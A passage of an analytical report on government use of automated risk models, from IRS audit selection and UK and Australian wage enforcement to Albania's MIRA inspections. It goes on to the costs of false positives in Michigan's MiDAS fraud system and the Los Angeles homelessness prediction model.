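The head of the IRS acknowledged the racial disparity in 2023 and promised changes. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the agency, later reported that the division responsible for most EITC audits started 183,607 of them in the 2023 financial year and 86,521 in 2024, a fall of 53 per cent (*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024*, 2025).

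The same division's other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107, so it started nearly as many audits overall as before. Almost all the audits it had planned for 2024 were of people with incomes below $400,000, so the division mostly shifted from auditing one group of ordinary taxpayers to auditing another, whatever the IRS was doing about the rich elsewhere.

The IRS also introduced a new scoring model within the Dependent Database and planned two pilots, both of which use machine learning:

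- The first model competes with the Dependent Database at finding people who don't qualify for refundable credits. The IRS expected to start this pilot in the 2025 financial year and have results about a year later.
- The second selects EITC returns that may overstate business expenses. This pilot started in August 2024, and the IRS expected preliminary results in June 2025.

The first pilot keeps the old objective and is meant to predict it more accurately. That could reduce the part of the gap caused by prediction errors, but would leave the part caused by the objective.

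The second pilot comes closer to what Elzayn and colleagues proposed, but it tests only part of their idea because it covers business expenses and uses only postal audits. A claimant can post receipts for expenses, but auditors can't easily discover by post that a builder took cash for half the year's jobs. Even if the pilot finds little money, ranking by total underreporting might still find more.

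TIGTA also found that the IRS had no goals for reducing the disparity. The agency planned to wait until most audits had closed, estimate the race of the people it had audited and compare the results with earlier studies. It hadn't decided what to do with the findings. Officials said that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit, whatever their demographics. The 2014 audits fell well short of that standard, so the IRS could use it to measure success. The agency agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

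The IRS doesn't appear to have published results from either pilot. In 2024, GAO made six recommendations, including that the IRS calculate the no-change rate excluding people who don't reply. The IRS agreed to all six, but GAO still listed them all as open after its January 2025 updates. Some of the risk scores in the Dependent Database had not changed since 2001.

### A model for large partnerships

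The IRS has also built software to select audits of partnerships owned by some of the richest taxpayers. A partnership pays no income tax, but passes its profits and losses to its partners, who report them on their own returns. Some partnerships have hundreds of thousands of partners, many of which are also partnerships. The audit rate for partnerships with at least $10 million in assets fell from 2.7 per cent for 2011 to less than 0.1 per cent for 2023.

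TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026) describes how the new model worked. Specialists identified the kinds of transaction they considered risky. The software then assessed 282,884 partnership returns for 2021 and selected 1,617 of the largest for consideration. Staff narrowed these to 150 and then to 78, and later added four connected partnerships.

By the end of 2025, the IRS had closed 36 of the 82 cases, 33 of them (92 per cent) with no change. It had closed the other three either with an adjustment or without an audit, but TIGTA's published report redacts the number of each.

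This is a poor result, but it may look worse than it is. Audits that find nothing tend to finish sooner, so the 43 still under way may well include more that lead to a change. The older methods didn't do much better either. GAO found that more than 80 per cent of large-partnership audits for 2010 to 2018 ended without a change. At that rate, about 29 of the 36 would have done so. (GAO's group isn't quite the same. Its definition of "large" covered only 20,052 partnerships in 2019.)

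An audit that ends without a change doesn't prove that the partnership paid the right tax, because the examiners may have missed something in a complicated structure. Audits of complex partnerships still bring in an estimated $20 for every dollar spent, according to a study that TIGTA cites and the IRS took part in.

A lack of data may be part of the problem. Elzayn and colleagues could train their model on thousands of random audits of EITC claimants, while the IRS audited only 54 large partnerships for 2019. An agency that rarely audits a group has few examples to learn from about how that group underreports. GAO recommended that the IRS also examine a representative sample of partnership returns, including ones its models hadn't marked as risky, and counts the recommendation as implemented.

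The IRS also tried a simpler method. In October 2023 it wrote to 483 partnerships whose balance sheets contained a discrepancy and asked them to explain or correct it. It warned that they could be audited if they didn't reply or if it rejected their reply. According to TIGTA, 163 didn't reply, and the IRS rejected the replies of another 182. In April 2024 it decided not to audit any of them, because it lacked the staff and too little time remained under the three-year limit.

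The partnerships' letters weren't audits and didn't require a reply, so a partnership that ignored one lost nothing, whereas an EITC claimant who ignores an audit letter generally loses the credit. The IRS can also simply refuse to pay a credit, but it can't collect unreported tax from a partnership's owners until it works out what they owe. That requires experienced examiners, even when software has chosen the right partnership.

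### Partnership audits and staff cuts

The IRS started 6,709 partnership audits in the 2023 financial year, 2,285 in 2024 and 1,589 in 2025, a drop of 76 per cent in two years. The figures come from a TIGTA report of August 2026, which Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026) summarises.

About 86 per cent of the fall had happened by the end of September 2024, and over that year the number of audit and collection staff rose from 20,098 to 27,217. Michigan Public's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?*, an NPR story, links the fall to the loss of thousands of auditors in 2025, but the timing fits only the last part of it. TIGTA attributes the fall to a reorganisation, staff movements and training delays, and then to the cuts.

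Audits of large partnerships fell most steeply while the IRS had extra money, a growing staff and a public commitment to do more of them. Reorganisation and slow training explain the fall at least as well as a reluctance to audit, which an outsider might have inferred from the number of audits alone.

Staff cuts left the IRS with 17,517 people in audit and collection by January 2026, about 36 per cent fewer than at the end of the 2024 financial year, according to CFO Brew. Congress had given the agency $79.4 billion in extra funding in 2022 but had reduced this to about $26 billion by February 2026. Most of the money it took back had been for enforcement.

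The cuts also reduced audits of individuals, with a somewhat larger fall for high earners. Taxgirl reports that the IRS started about 58,000 audits of people with incomes over $400,000 in 2024 and 43,000 in 2025, a fall of about a quarter. Audits of everyone else fell by about a fifth, from about 329,000 to 264,000.

Revenue from audits fell 35 per cent in 2025, from $10 billion to $6.5 billion, but revenue from collecting tax the IRS already knew people owed hardly changed, at $81.8 billion. The agency had restarted several kinds of automated demand in February 2024, and software can go on sending these after staff leave. The additional tax the IRS proposed after postal audits rose from $6 billion to $7.7 billion, while the amount from in-person audits was lower than two years earlier.

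IRS chief executive Frank Bisignano told lawmakers that the agency was using technology to target audits more efficiently, according to Michigan Public. Better selection can save examiners' time. But if the staff who handle difficult cases leave and the automated letters continue, enforcement will shift towards simple errors and known debts, even if nobody changes the software or its objective.

### Credits and refunds that people miss

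The research audits also record when taxpayers pay too much. Elzayn and colleagues allow underreporting to be "positive or negative", where a negative amount means that the taxpayer reported more tax than they owed. In principle, the same model could identify both people who probably owe the IRS money, at the top of its ranking, and people to whom the IRS probably owes money, at the bottom. It might not work well at the bottom, since the researchers were testing the top of the ranking.

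The IRS's Automated Substitute for Return program uses information from third parties to identify people who didn't file a tax return and construct returns for some of them, according to the agency's *Compliance presence*. The agency then charges them tax, interest and penalties. Someone who didn't file and is due a refund normally has to send in a return to get it, usually within three years.

The IRS has two standard notices for people who file a return but don't claim the EITC. CP09 goes to those who may qualify with a child, and CP27 to those who may qualify without one. Recipients must complete a form and post it back before the IRS will pay. This is much like DWP's letters about Pension Credit, and people who distrust or overlook official post will presumably miss out in the same way.

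The IRS has sometimes paid people who made no claim. In December 2024 it announced automatic payments to about one million people who had filed a return for 2021 but hadn't claimed the Recovery Rebate Credit, a pandemic payment. They received up to $1,400 each, about $2.4 billion in total. The IRS could do this because it already held most of the facts it needed to work out who qualified.

Paying the EITC to parents in this way would be harder, because the amount depends on where their children live. The IRS often can't tell, which is also one reason it audits some of the wrong parents. Paying workers without children would be easier, since their credit depends mainly on their age and income. But they also have the least to gain, as their maximum credit was $496 in 2014.

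## Automated detection of unpaid wages

In the four-person file, D's employer pays D 320 less than the minimum wage requires, and the state neither owes this money nor is owed it. *Wage theft* is an employer's failure, deliberate or not, to pay wages or entitlements required by law or contract. Critics who think that institutions mostly automate the search for what citizens owe would expect governments to leave it to D to complain.

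But public bodies in Britain, Australia and Albania have built software that helps to find employers who underpay their workers or hide them from the authorities. Some of it uses the same payroll reports that tax and benefit offices rely on. These systems are counterexamples to the critics' first premise, although most only identify workplaces to inspect and can't calculate what the employer owes.

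### Complaints and targeting in Britain

HMRC enforces the minimum wage as well as collecting tax. It investigates an employer when a worker complains or when its own staff select the employer using a risk model, which combines payroll reports with past complaints, intelligence and information from other enforcement bodies. The Department for Business and Trade's *National Living Wage and National Minimum Wage* (2025) shows how much HMRC has found through each route.

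| How the case began | Arrears found, 2023-24 | Arrears found, 2024-25 |
|---|---|---|
| HMRC picked the employer | £6.4m for 47,000 workers | £3.1m for 12,000 workers |
| A worker complained | £1.2m for 5,000 workers | £2.7m for 13,000 workers |

HMRC found more than half of the arrears in both years in cases it selected itself, so a tax authority already uses payroll data to get money for people like D.

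The sharp fall in detected underpayment is harder to interpret. The department says that large retailers, which used to account for many of the underpaid workers, now comply better. Ministers had also asked HMRC to concentrate on workers who had lost more, and the average arrears per worker rose from £146 to £229. HMRC also investigated some employers at low and medium risk, partly to test whether firms that ignore its advice are more likely to underpay.

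Better compliance can't be the full explanation. *Labour Market Outlook Q1 2026* (Slaughter, 2026), a report for the Resolution Foundation think tank, estimates that 445,000 jobs paid less than the minimum wage in 2025, up from 382,000 a year earlier. The 2025 figure is 22 per cent of the jobs the minimum wage covers. The estimate draws on a survey of employers, so it probably misses many hours that employers don't record.

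HMRC got better at choosing which employers to investigate, as the share of its targeted cases in which it found arrears rose from 24 to 32 per cent. DWP's Targeted Case Reviews found something incorrect in 21 per cent of claims. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because HMRC leaves out cases meant only to educate employers and DWP includes some random checks.

### Workers who don't complain

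HMRC received 4,409 complaints in 2024-25, about one for every hundred underpaid jobs. One complaint can lead inspectors to a whole workforce, but most underpaid workers evidently never contact HMRC.

Some workers don't know that they could raise a concern. In a 2023 survey that Slaughter cites, 61 per cent of private-sector employees said they wouldn't know where to take one. About 1.4 million workers said in 2023-24 that they didn't get a payslip, and underpayment is hard to spot without one.

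Other workers have good reasons not to complain. In *United Kingdom Labour Market Enforcement Strategy 2025 to 2026*, Beels (2025), then the government's director of labour market enforcement, lists factors that make underpayment and exploitation more likely. Several also make complaining dangerous. A farm worker's visa and housing, for instance, may both depend on the employer. Migrant workers who approach an enforcement body also risk having their details passed to the Home Office, which handles immigration.

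The pattern seems similar in Australia. *Mapping wage theft with data science* (Kariotis and Howe, 2021) cites a trade union survey in which only 25 per cent of young workers had tried to do anything about wage theft. The paper suggests that many feared losing their jobs, which were usually casual.

An inspectorate that only answers complaints will tend to help workers who can risk complaining. This is the best argument for using data to choose which employers to inspect, but the data can have the same bias. If analysts fit a model mainly to cases that began with complaints, it will give high rankings to the kinds of workplace where people complain, and may miss those where workers are too frightened to.

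### Spending, recoveries and penalties

The UK had one labour inspector for every 24,000 workers in 2024, according to Slaughter, while the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, recommends one for every 10,000. HMRC had a budget of £31.5 million for enforcing the minimum wage in 2024-25. DWP's funding for tackling fraud and error comes to about £744 million a year.

That is less clear evidence of priorities than it seems, because the losses also differ in size. If each of the 445,000 underpaid jobs is short by £229, the average HMRC found, the total is about £102 million, compared with £9.9 billion in benefit overpayments.

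```
minimum wage:   £31.5m / £102m   = 31p of enforcement per £1 lost
benefits:       £744m  / £9.9bn  =  8p of enforcement per £1 lost
```

This is a crude guess, and the real average loss may be much higher. But it would have to exceed about £940 per job before the government was spending less, per pound lost, on the minimum wage than on overpaid benefits. The difference in budgets therefore isn't good evidence that the government cares less about underpaid workers. (Holiday pay would change the comparison a good deal. Employers reported no paid holiday for as many as 2.2 million jobs in 2025, and workers have had to take such claims to a tribunal themselves.)

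HMRC identified 25,200 underpaid workers in 2024-25, equal to about 6 per cent of the estimated number of underpaid jobs, and spent more than £5 for every £1 of arrears it found. DWP's case reviews save more than they cost, but DWP counts the future overpayments they prevent, while HMRC counts only the arrears it finds. If HMRC also counted the future underpayments it prevents, minimum wage enforcement would look better, but the total would probably still be less than its budget.

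The low chance of detection also weakens the penalties. An employer who gets caught must pay the arrears and normally a penalty of twice as much, which halves if the employer pays everything within 14 days. There is no penalty on arrears that employers correct themselves, which made up 47 per cent of the total in 2024-25. For an employer who underpays by 100 and cares only about money, the calculation is simple:

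```
                       cost if caught      underpaying costs more than it gains if
full penalty           100 + 200 = 300     the chance of getting caught is above 33%
prompt payment         100 + 100 = 200     ... above 50%
self-correction        100                 never
```

Slaughter puts the real chance of detection at 13 per cent at most. At that rate, an employer who faces the full penalty can expect to pay 39 for every 100 withheld. Better selection of cases could therefore deter underpayment as well as recover arrears, because underpaying becomes less attractive as the chance of detection rises.

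Australia's national workplace regulator, the Fair Work Ombudsman, recovers far more than HMRC. It recovered A$358 million in 2024-25, according to its announcement *$358 million back-paid to Australian workers* (2025). *Fair Work ramps up wage underpayment recovery blitz* (Kelly, 2026) reports more than A$450 million for over 181,000 workers the following year, or about A$2,500 each. The regulator enforces a much wider range of pay and entitlements than HMRC, including minimum rates for particular industries, so the totals don't show that it is better at finding underpayment.

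Proactive investigations also account for only a small share of the unpaid wages recovered in Australia. The regulator opened 86 per cent more of them in 2025-26 than the year before, but they recovered only about A$45 million, a tenth of the total. Nearly half of all recoveries came from large companies.

The regulator uses AI in this work but has disclosed little about how. APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Ombudsman* (2026) reproduces the regulator's official statement, which lists internal uses under "compliance and fraud detection" and commits staff to checking every output and making every decision. The statement doesn't name any system, so readers can't tell from it whether software helps choose which employers to investigate.

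### Prediction from past inspections

Analysts can also predict wage theft by fitting a risk-scoring model to the results of past inspections. Kariotis and Howe mention American research that used such predictions to decide which wage theft cases to investigate first. They were planning a similar tool for Australian regulators, funded by a charitable foundation.

Albania has gone further and uses predictions to plan most of its labour inspections. The inspectorate developed its system, the Matrix of Intelligence and Risk Assessment (MIRA), with the ILO, using EU funding. Huibregtse explains in *AI provides innovative ways to improve compliance with labour laws* that MIRA applies nine machine-learning algorithms to the records of past inspections. Each record contains more than 100 variables, including the firm's size, industry, location, working hours and past violations.

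One method that researchers have tried on the Albanian data is associative classification, which produces rules that an inspector can read, according to ILO ESAP 2's *Data Mining and Machine Learning*. Suppose inspectors found undeclared workers in 20 per cent of all past inspections, but in 120 of the 200 inspections of small restaurants in July and August. The method could then produce this rule:

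```
IF restaurant AND fewer than 10 staff AND month is July or August
THEN undeclared work (60% of past cases)
```

An inspector who thinks the rule is out of date can say so, which is harder with a random forest.

Huibregtse, an ILO official who co-wrote the study of this method, reports that machine learning improved the prediction of undeclared work by 30 per cent over the old red-flag system. She doesn't say what the 30 per cent measures. She also quotes the inspectorate's head of risk analysis, who says that planned inspections find about 68 per cent of the informal employment cases and calls this a noticeable improvement on unplanned inspections.

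It may not be an improvement at all. About 70 per cent of inspections are planned with MIRA, so if the two figures cover the same period, planned inspections find slightly fewer cases each than the others do:

```
planned:    68% of cases / 70% of inspections = 0.97
others:     32% of cases / 30% of inspections = 1.07
```

MIRA could still be useful, because the other inspections may be unusually hard to outperform. Huibregtse calls them random but says the inspectorate selects them for reasons other than MIRA's predictions. Albania's chief inspector has since said that the "random" inspections, 15 per cent of the total, start from complaints and accidents (*Scan TV's 20% more foreign workers in Albania in 2025*), so somebody has already reported a problem at those workplaces. Truly random visits would be a fairer test and would also show what MIRA misses where nobody complains.

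MIRA also looks mainly for undeclared work, meaning jobs that an employer hides from the authorities, along with other breaches of labour and safety law. A worker in a hidden job may receive full pay while the state loses tax and social contributions. MIRA is therefore good evidence that governments use automation to find wrongdoing by employers, but weaker evidence that they use it to find unpaid wages.

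All these models depend on what inspectors found in the past. In *Director of Labour Market Enforcement Concluding Statement*, Beels (2026) compares this to "driving by looking in the rear view mirror". She thinks HMRC in particular already holds a lot of data that machine learning could help analyse.

Missing results are another problem. In 26 per cent of the cases HMRC closed in 2024-25, it couldn't test the employer's records properly, for example because the records were poor or the firm had gone into liquidation. If analysts recorded these cases as "no arrears found", their model would rate employers who keep bad records as low risk. Leaving the cases out would avoid this mistake, but the model would have no examples of such employers to learn from.

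### Payroll records without true hours

British payroll reports give hours only in broad bands, so nobody can calculate D's hourly wage from them. The bands can still reveal some underpayment. In the example country, the lawful minimum for thirty hours a week, or 130 hours a month, is 1,560 a month. If someone in the band for thirty hours or more earned 1,500 in a month, their pay looks unlawful however many hours they worked.

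This check would miss D, who earns 1,600. It would also produce false positives, because employers report normal hours, so someone who took a week's unpaid leave would look underpaid. HMRC could use the result as a reason to ask questions, but not as proof of a debt.

The 2022 consultation on the plan to collect exact hours, since abandoned, explicitly linked data on actual hours to better enforcement of the minimum wage, according to Tax Journal's *Improving HMRC's data collection*. But HMRC's memorandum for the 2024 draft rules didn't mention the minimum wage.

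Employers already had most of the figures. HMRC (2023) reported broad agreement among consultation respondents that employers could manage to report actual hours for hourly paid staff and contractual hours for salaried staff. HMRC's *(Draft) Statutory Instruments impacts* based its cost estimate partly on data that employers must already keep under minimum wage rules.

Even so, the plan would have helped D only if the employer was fairly honest, because it covered *paid* hours. If D's employer paid for 133 of the 160 hours and ignored the rest, the report would show 1,600 for 133 hours, or 12.03 an hour, which is lawful. Exact reporting would have caught employers who openly paid too low a rate, but not a care company that leaves out the time its staff spend travelling between clients, which Beels says payslips in social care may not capture. Workers whose employers wrongly treat them as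 self-employed don't appear on the payroll at all.

To find missing hours, an inspector needs evidence the employer didn't write, such as a worker's diary, a door-entry log or an interview. Better software won't remove this obstacle to automating D's query.

### Unpaid pension contributions in Australia

Pension contributions are much easier to check because they depend on pay, not hours. Under Australia's superannuation ("super") system, employers must pay 12 per cent of a worker's ordinary earnings into a pension fund. Employers report pay to the tax office every payday, and the funds report the contributions they receive.

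If an employer reports ordinary earnings of A$2,000, the worker's super fund should receive A$240. If only A$140 arrives, the tax office can find the A$100 shortfall by comparing two files. The Australian Taxation Office (2025) announced that it had returned more than A$1 billion in unpaid super to workers, though it is unclear how much of that began with a data match.

This case is the clearest counterexample to the critics' first premise. The same tax office supplied the annual income figures that Robodebt used against benefit claimants, but here its records help workers recover money from employers. The state has some interest too, since people with more super may need less state pension, but the contributions go into workers' own accounts.

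The tax office cannot use this method to detect an employer that underpays wages and then pays 12 per cent of the amount it reports, because the two files match.

### Uses of the payroll feed

| What a government uses payroll reports for | What it compares | What the comparison can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting income tax | Pay and the tax deducted from it | How much the employer must hand over |
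| Working out Universal Credit | Pay and the benefit rules | The month's payment, whether higher or lower |
| Finding unpaid super in Australia | Pay and the contributions a fund received | How much is missing, if the reported pay is right |
| Enforcing the UK minimum wage | Pay, complaints and other intelligence | Which employers to visit |

The first three comparisons produce an amount of money, while the minimum wage check produces a list of places to look. It therefore needs far more staff for each pound it recovers, even though HMRC has payroll reports for the whole country.

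The difference comes from what the reports contain. Officials designed the British reports around tax and benefits, so someone writing a new query today can look for D, but only by using fields chosen for other purposes.

### The Fair Work Agency

On 7 April 2026 the UK opened the Fair Work Agency, which brings together several bodies that enforce workers' rights. The agency is now legally responsible for enforcing the minimum wage, but HMRC does the work under contract until April 2027, when about 500 staff will move to the agency. In 2027 the agency will also begin to enforce holiday pay, which no public body has done before. Holiday pay breaches affect about five times as many jobs as minimum wage underpayment.

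Slaughter saw no sign that the government meant to increase the agency's resources. According to the Career Development Institute's *UK Government publishes strategic direction for Fair Work Agency*, the agency's budget for 2026-27 has since risen from £47.4 million to £60.1 million to reflect its broader remit.

Ministers have asked for "a unified data and intelligence infrastructure" to support enforcement based on risk, in a passage that the law firm Littler quotes. The Fair Work Agency (2026) has set out what it will do in its first year:

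- develop software that collects information from public sources online
- design and start buying a single case management system, with AI to manage the flow of cases
- secure real-time access to the HMRC systems that minimum wage staff need
- publish a tool that explains payslips and a holiday pay calculator

None of these tools predicts which employers underpay. AI that manages the flow of cases will mostly help with employers the agency already knows about, and the payslip tool will help workers who have a payslip and suspect they are being underpaid.

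Access to HMRC's systems may matter most. The people who enforce the minimum wage currently work for HMRC, which holds the payroll data. After April 2027 they will work for a different organisation, and the risk model could get worse if their access becomes slower or narrower.

The government also wants the agency to tackle illegal working. Slaughter recommends a firewall between the agency's data and immigration enforcement, because without one, migrant workers who report underpayment could face removal from the country. The Dutch amendment on proactive services carried a similar risk.

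### Employers' own payroll software

Employers have the records that governments lack, including rosters, timesheets and contracts, and many now pay for software that checks them. Australian employers have had a strong reason to do so since 1 January 2025, when deliberate underpayment became a federal crime. The Fair Work Ombudsman (2025) has set up a criminal investigations branch to handle such cases.

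A survey of 540 business and payroll decision-makers found that 77 per cent of their organisations used AI for payroll compliance, according to IDM's *Payroll complexity drives AI Compliance*. Yellow Canary, a payroll compliance company, commissioned the survey, which covered organisations with at least 50 staff. The 77 per cent includes uses such as tracking changes in the law. Only 42 per cent of the organisations used AI to monitor the payroll itself for problems.

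Other answers suggest that the technology hasn't solved the problem of paying people correctly. Only 64 per cent of the organisations were fully confident that they did so, and their biggest worry was how to interpret the agreements and industry rules that set pay. They spent an average of A$272,000 on payroll compliance audits in 2025, which a small restaurant can't afford.

These tools can find underpayments that no government query could, but the employer decides whether to run them, how far back to look and what to do with the results. The Fair Work Ombudsman completed 1,161 matters involving large companies in 2025-26, of which 1,051 were disputes, 73 were investigations that the regulator began itself and only 37 were self-reports. Some companies may have repaid their workers without telling the regulator.

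## Who bears the cost of a mistake

An employer whose payroll software wrongly reports an underpayment can resolve the error by checking the timesheets. If a benefit agency's software wrongly reports an overpayment, the claimant may have no income until someone reviews the case. The direction of automation doesn't determine who is harmed by a false positive, because two agencies can search for the same kind of debt and treat the people they wrongly flag very differently.

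### What happens to 4,900 people

Suppose an agency pays about 400 a month to each of 100,000 claimants and has overpaid 2 per cent of them. Its software flags 90 per cent of the overpaid claimants and 5 per cent of the others.

| | Claimants | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpaid | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 |
| Paid correctly | 98,000 | 4,900 | 93,100 |
| Total | 100,000 | 6,700 | 93,300 |

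At those rates, only 27 per cent of the flags are correct. Correctly paid claimants outnumber overpaid ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among the correctly paid produces more flags than a high detection rate among the overpaid.

The agency could stop paying everyone the software flags until they prove their figures are right. If that takes two months, the 4,900 go without 3.9 million that the law entitles them to. If one in ten of them never replies and stops receiving the benefit, 490 people lose 400 a month each, and an agency that measures its success by savings may well count that as money saved.

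Or the agency could keep paying, and have staff ring each person to offer help with correcting the claim. At 50 a call, the 4,900 unnecessary calls cost 245,000, which comes out of the agency's budget. The claimants lose a few minutes each. (The agency also goes on overpaying the other 1,800 until it reaches them, so this design isn't free even when the flags are right.)

The choice also affects how many false positives the agency will accept. Suppose an analyst proposes a lower threshold that would catch 95 per cent of overpaid claimants but wrongly flag 15 per cent of the rest. This would find 100 more overpayments and add 9,800 false positives. An agency that rings every flagged claimant would spend another 495,000, or 4,950 for each extra overpayment, and would probably reject the change. An agency that stops payments automatically would pay almost nothing for the extra flags, so it has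 much less reason to do so.

When the state searches for unclaimed benefits, its mistakes can still fall on individuals rather than on the state. When DWP wrote to pensioners who didn't qualify for Pension Credit, some of them spent time on claims that failed. An agency would do more harm if it paid people automatically and later demanded the money back.

### Fraud by default in Michigan

Under the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), claimants bore nearly all the consequences of a mistake. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the system in October 2013. Gilman (2026) reports in *Code and Consequences* that MiDAS cost $47 million and that the agency laid off a third of its staff along with the change, including nearly the whole fraud investigation unit.

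The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* sets out how the system worked:

1. The software compared employers' quarterly wage reports with benefit claims from the previous six years, and flagged people who had both wages and benefits in the same quarter.
2. If the employer hadn't broken the wages down by week, the software spread them evenly over all 13 weeks. This is the same mistake as the income averaging in Robodebt.
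3. The software sent the claimant a questionnaire, by post or through an online account. People with online accounts got an email telling them to check for correspondence, with no mention of fraud.
4. The claimant had 10 days to reply online, or 14 by post.
5. The software or a member of staff applied a set of if-then rules to the reply, or to the lack of one.
6. If the result was fraud, the claimant had 30 days to appeal. After that the agency could take their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

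The rules in step 5 included these:

```
IF no reply by the deadline                             -> intentional fraud
IF reason given = "I needed the money"                  -> intentional fraud
IF reason given = someone else reported for me          -> intentional fraud
IF reason given = someone else filed my claim for me    -> intentional fraud
```

The last three rules applied even to people who had answered on the same form that they hadn't intentionally given false information. Under Michigan law, fraud requires that the claimant caused an overpayment through an intentional and material misrepresentation. MiDAS could not test for intent. Its specified objective was to find discrepancies followed by silence or by certain answers, and the agency treated those discrepancies as fraud.

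The penalty was normally twice the overpayment for amounts under $500 and four times for amounts of $500 or more, with interest at 1 per cent a month. Someone who had received $1,000 too much through an honest mistake should have owed $1,000, but a finding of fraud raised the bill to $5,000. The agency told Patti Jo Cahoo, whose name is on the federal lawsuit, that she owed $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380.

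One of the contractors, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended automation to change an office culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they saw it as "too punitive on the claimant". The recommendation is written evidence of a designer's aim, which outsiders usually have to infer. It doesn't show that anyone wanted false findings, since reluctant staff may have been overlooking real fraud. But their reluctance was also one of the few protections claimants had, and the automation was meant to overcome it.

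According to the court, staff could carry out every stage of the MiDAS process except generating the questionnaire, and the agency estimated that only about 14.8 per cent of the findings were potentially fully automatic. Gilman, by contrast, writes that MiDAS made its accusations "without any human involvement". Staff involvement probably made little difference to claimants, because staff applied the same rules as the software. The court's opinion also describes emails and letters telling people to check their accounts, though many went to addresses that no longer worked. Gilman, relying on an earlier ruling that drew on the plaintiffs' complaint, says the agency sent neither. Somebody opened Cahoo's online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding of fraud.

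### Counting the false accusations

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency has said that computer errors led it to wrongly accuse about 40,000 people of fraud, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). The best evidence for the scale of these errors is the agency's review of 62,784 fraud findings that claimants hadn't appealed, which it reported in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

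| Who made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| Investigator, after a computer flag | 22,589 | 44% |

That comes to about 44,000 reversals, or 70 per cent. (One person could have several cases.) The 93 per cent error rate that Gilman gives comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 findings and doesn't describe the whole system. The investigators made fewer errors than the program, but their error rate was still 44 per cent, which is weak support for human review.

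A claimant falsely accused of fraud may still owe money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. If so, MiDAS may have been tolerable at finding overpayments but terrible at finding fraud, and much of the harm came from multiplying ordinary debts by five.

The agency had an obvious interest in that explanation, and its own figures are a reason to be cautious about it. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers 6,872 of the reversals, all from cases where staff had some involvement. In 72 per cent of them, the original finding had relied on averaged wages. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't. So nobody ever established whether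 many of these claimants had been overpaid.

The state gained from these mistakes while they lasted. Gilman reports that its penalty income rose from $3 million a year to $69 million. People lost homes and jobs, and some went bankrupt. The article puts the number of bankruptcies at more than 1,000 in one place and over 11,000 in another.

### Nine years to a settlement

The main steps between the launch and the final payment were these:

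- **April 2015:** claimants sued state officials in federal court.
- **August 2015:** the agency switched off automatic fraud findings.
- **November 2015:** the US Department of Labor reported that the agency's practices broke federal law.
- **December 2016:** state law now required an employee to verify any finding of fraud, FOX 17 (2016) reported.
- **February 2017:** the agency settled the federal case and agreed to review its old findings.
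- **July 2022:** the Michigan Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that claimants could seek damages from the state, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022).
- **October 2022:** the two sides announced a $20 million settlement.
- **January 2024:** a judge gave it final approval, as the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) records.

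About 3,200 people shared the $20 million, according to Bridge Michigan, which is roughly $6,250 each before legal fees. The money went only to people who had paid, or had lost tax refunds, without a chance to defend themselves. The agency had separately refunded more than $20.8 million after its review. In 2019, the State of Michigan asked the public to help trace about 500 people who were still owed refunds (*State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds*).

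Claimants paid first, and taxpayers later reimbursed some of them. The people who had built or run the system paid almost none of the cost. Two contractors paid $180,000 between them, according to Gilman. An appeals court ruled that the agency's supervisors weren't personally liable, because the claimants hadn't shown that the procedures violated clearly established law (summarised in Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023)). The federal trial judge had also refused to let a proposed class of about 67,000 people sue together, since MiDAS had affected them in different ways.

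### Homelessness prevention in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County uses a model that is wrong about as often as the one in the hypothetical example, but its mistakes have much milder consequences. It searches county records, including emergency room visits, psychiatric admissions, food assistance and arrests, for people at high risk of losing their homes in the next 18 months. About three in four of its flags were false in the data used to build it. Of the people it flagged, 24 per cent became homeless, compared with 7 per cent of the whole sample, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Preventing homelessness a statistical art to predict and measure the unknown* (2025).

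Someone wrongly flagged as high-risk may be offered help they didn't need. Los Angeles County's Homelessness Prevention Unit picks people at random from the high-risk list and tries to contact them. Those who enrol get a case manager for four to six months and an average of $6,469 towards rent, debts, food and other needs. Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues (2025), in *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit*, put the full cost at a little over $12,000 per household.

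If 24 per cent of the people who enrol would otherwise have become homeless, the county spends about $50,000 for each person in that group, including $38,000 on people who would have stayed housed. Much of the $38,000 probably still does some good. The California Policy Lab, the university institute that built the model, found in *The Homelessness Prevention Unit* that people on the list had more hospital stays, mental health crises and arrests than other eligible people, whether or not they became homeless.

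The model's mistakes also affect residents, however. In tests, it missed between 56 and 65 per cent of the people who became homeless, depending on their race or ethnicity, and the unit wouldn't have contacted those people. The unit serves only about 700 people a year, so money spent on someone who would have kept their housing anyway isn't available to someone who needs help to avoid homelessness. The county also searched the psychiatric and arrest records of the people on the list, none of whom had asked it to.

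It isn't yet clear whether the programme prevents homelessness. A randomised trial began in February 2023, with results due in 2027. For now the only evidence is from the pilot, in which the unit tried to contact 1,620 people and enrolled 335. Blackwell and colleagues compared these 335 with the rest over 18 months, adjusting for differences in their records.

| Within 18 months | Enrolled | Not enrolled (adjusted) | Statistically significant? |
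|---|---|---|---|
| Used a shelter or street outreach service | 1.8% | 6.2% | Yes |
| Any record of homelessness | 26.6% | 30.9% | No |
| Mental health crisis stabilisation | 5.4% | 9.4% | Yes |
| Arrest leading to jail | 8.1% | 13.9% | Yes |

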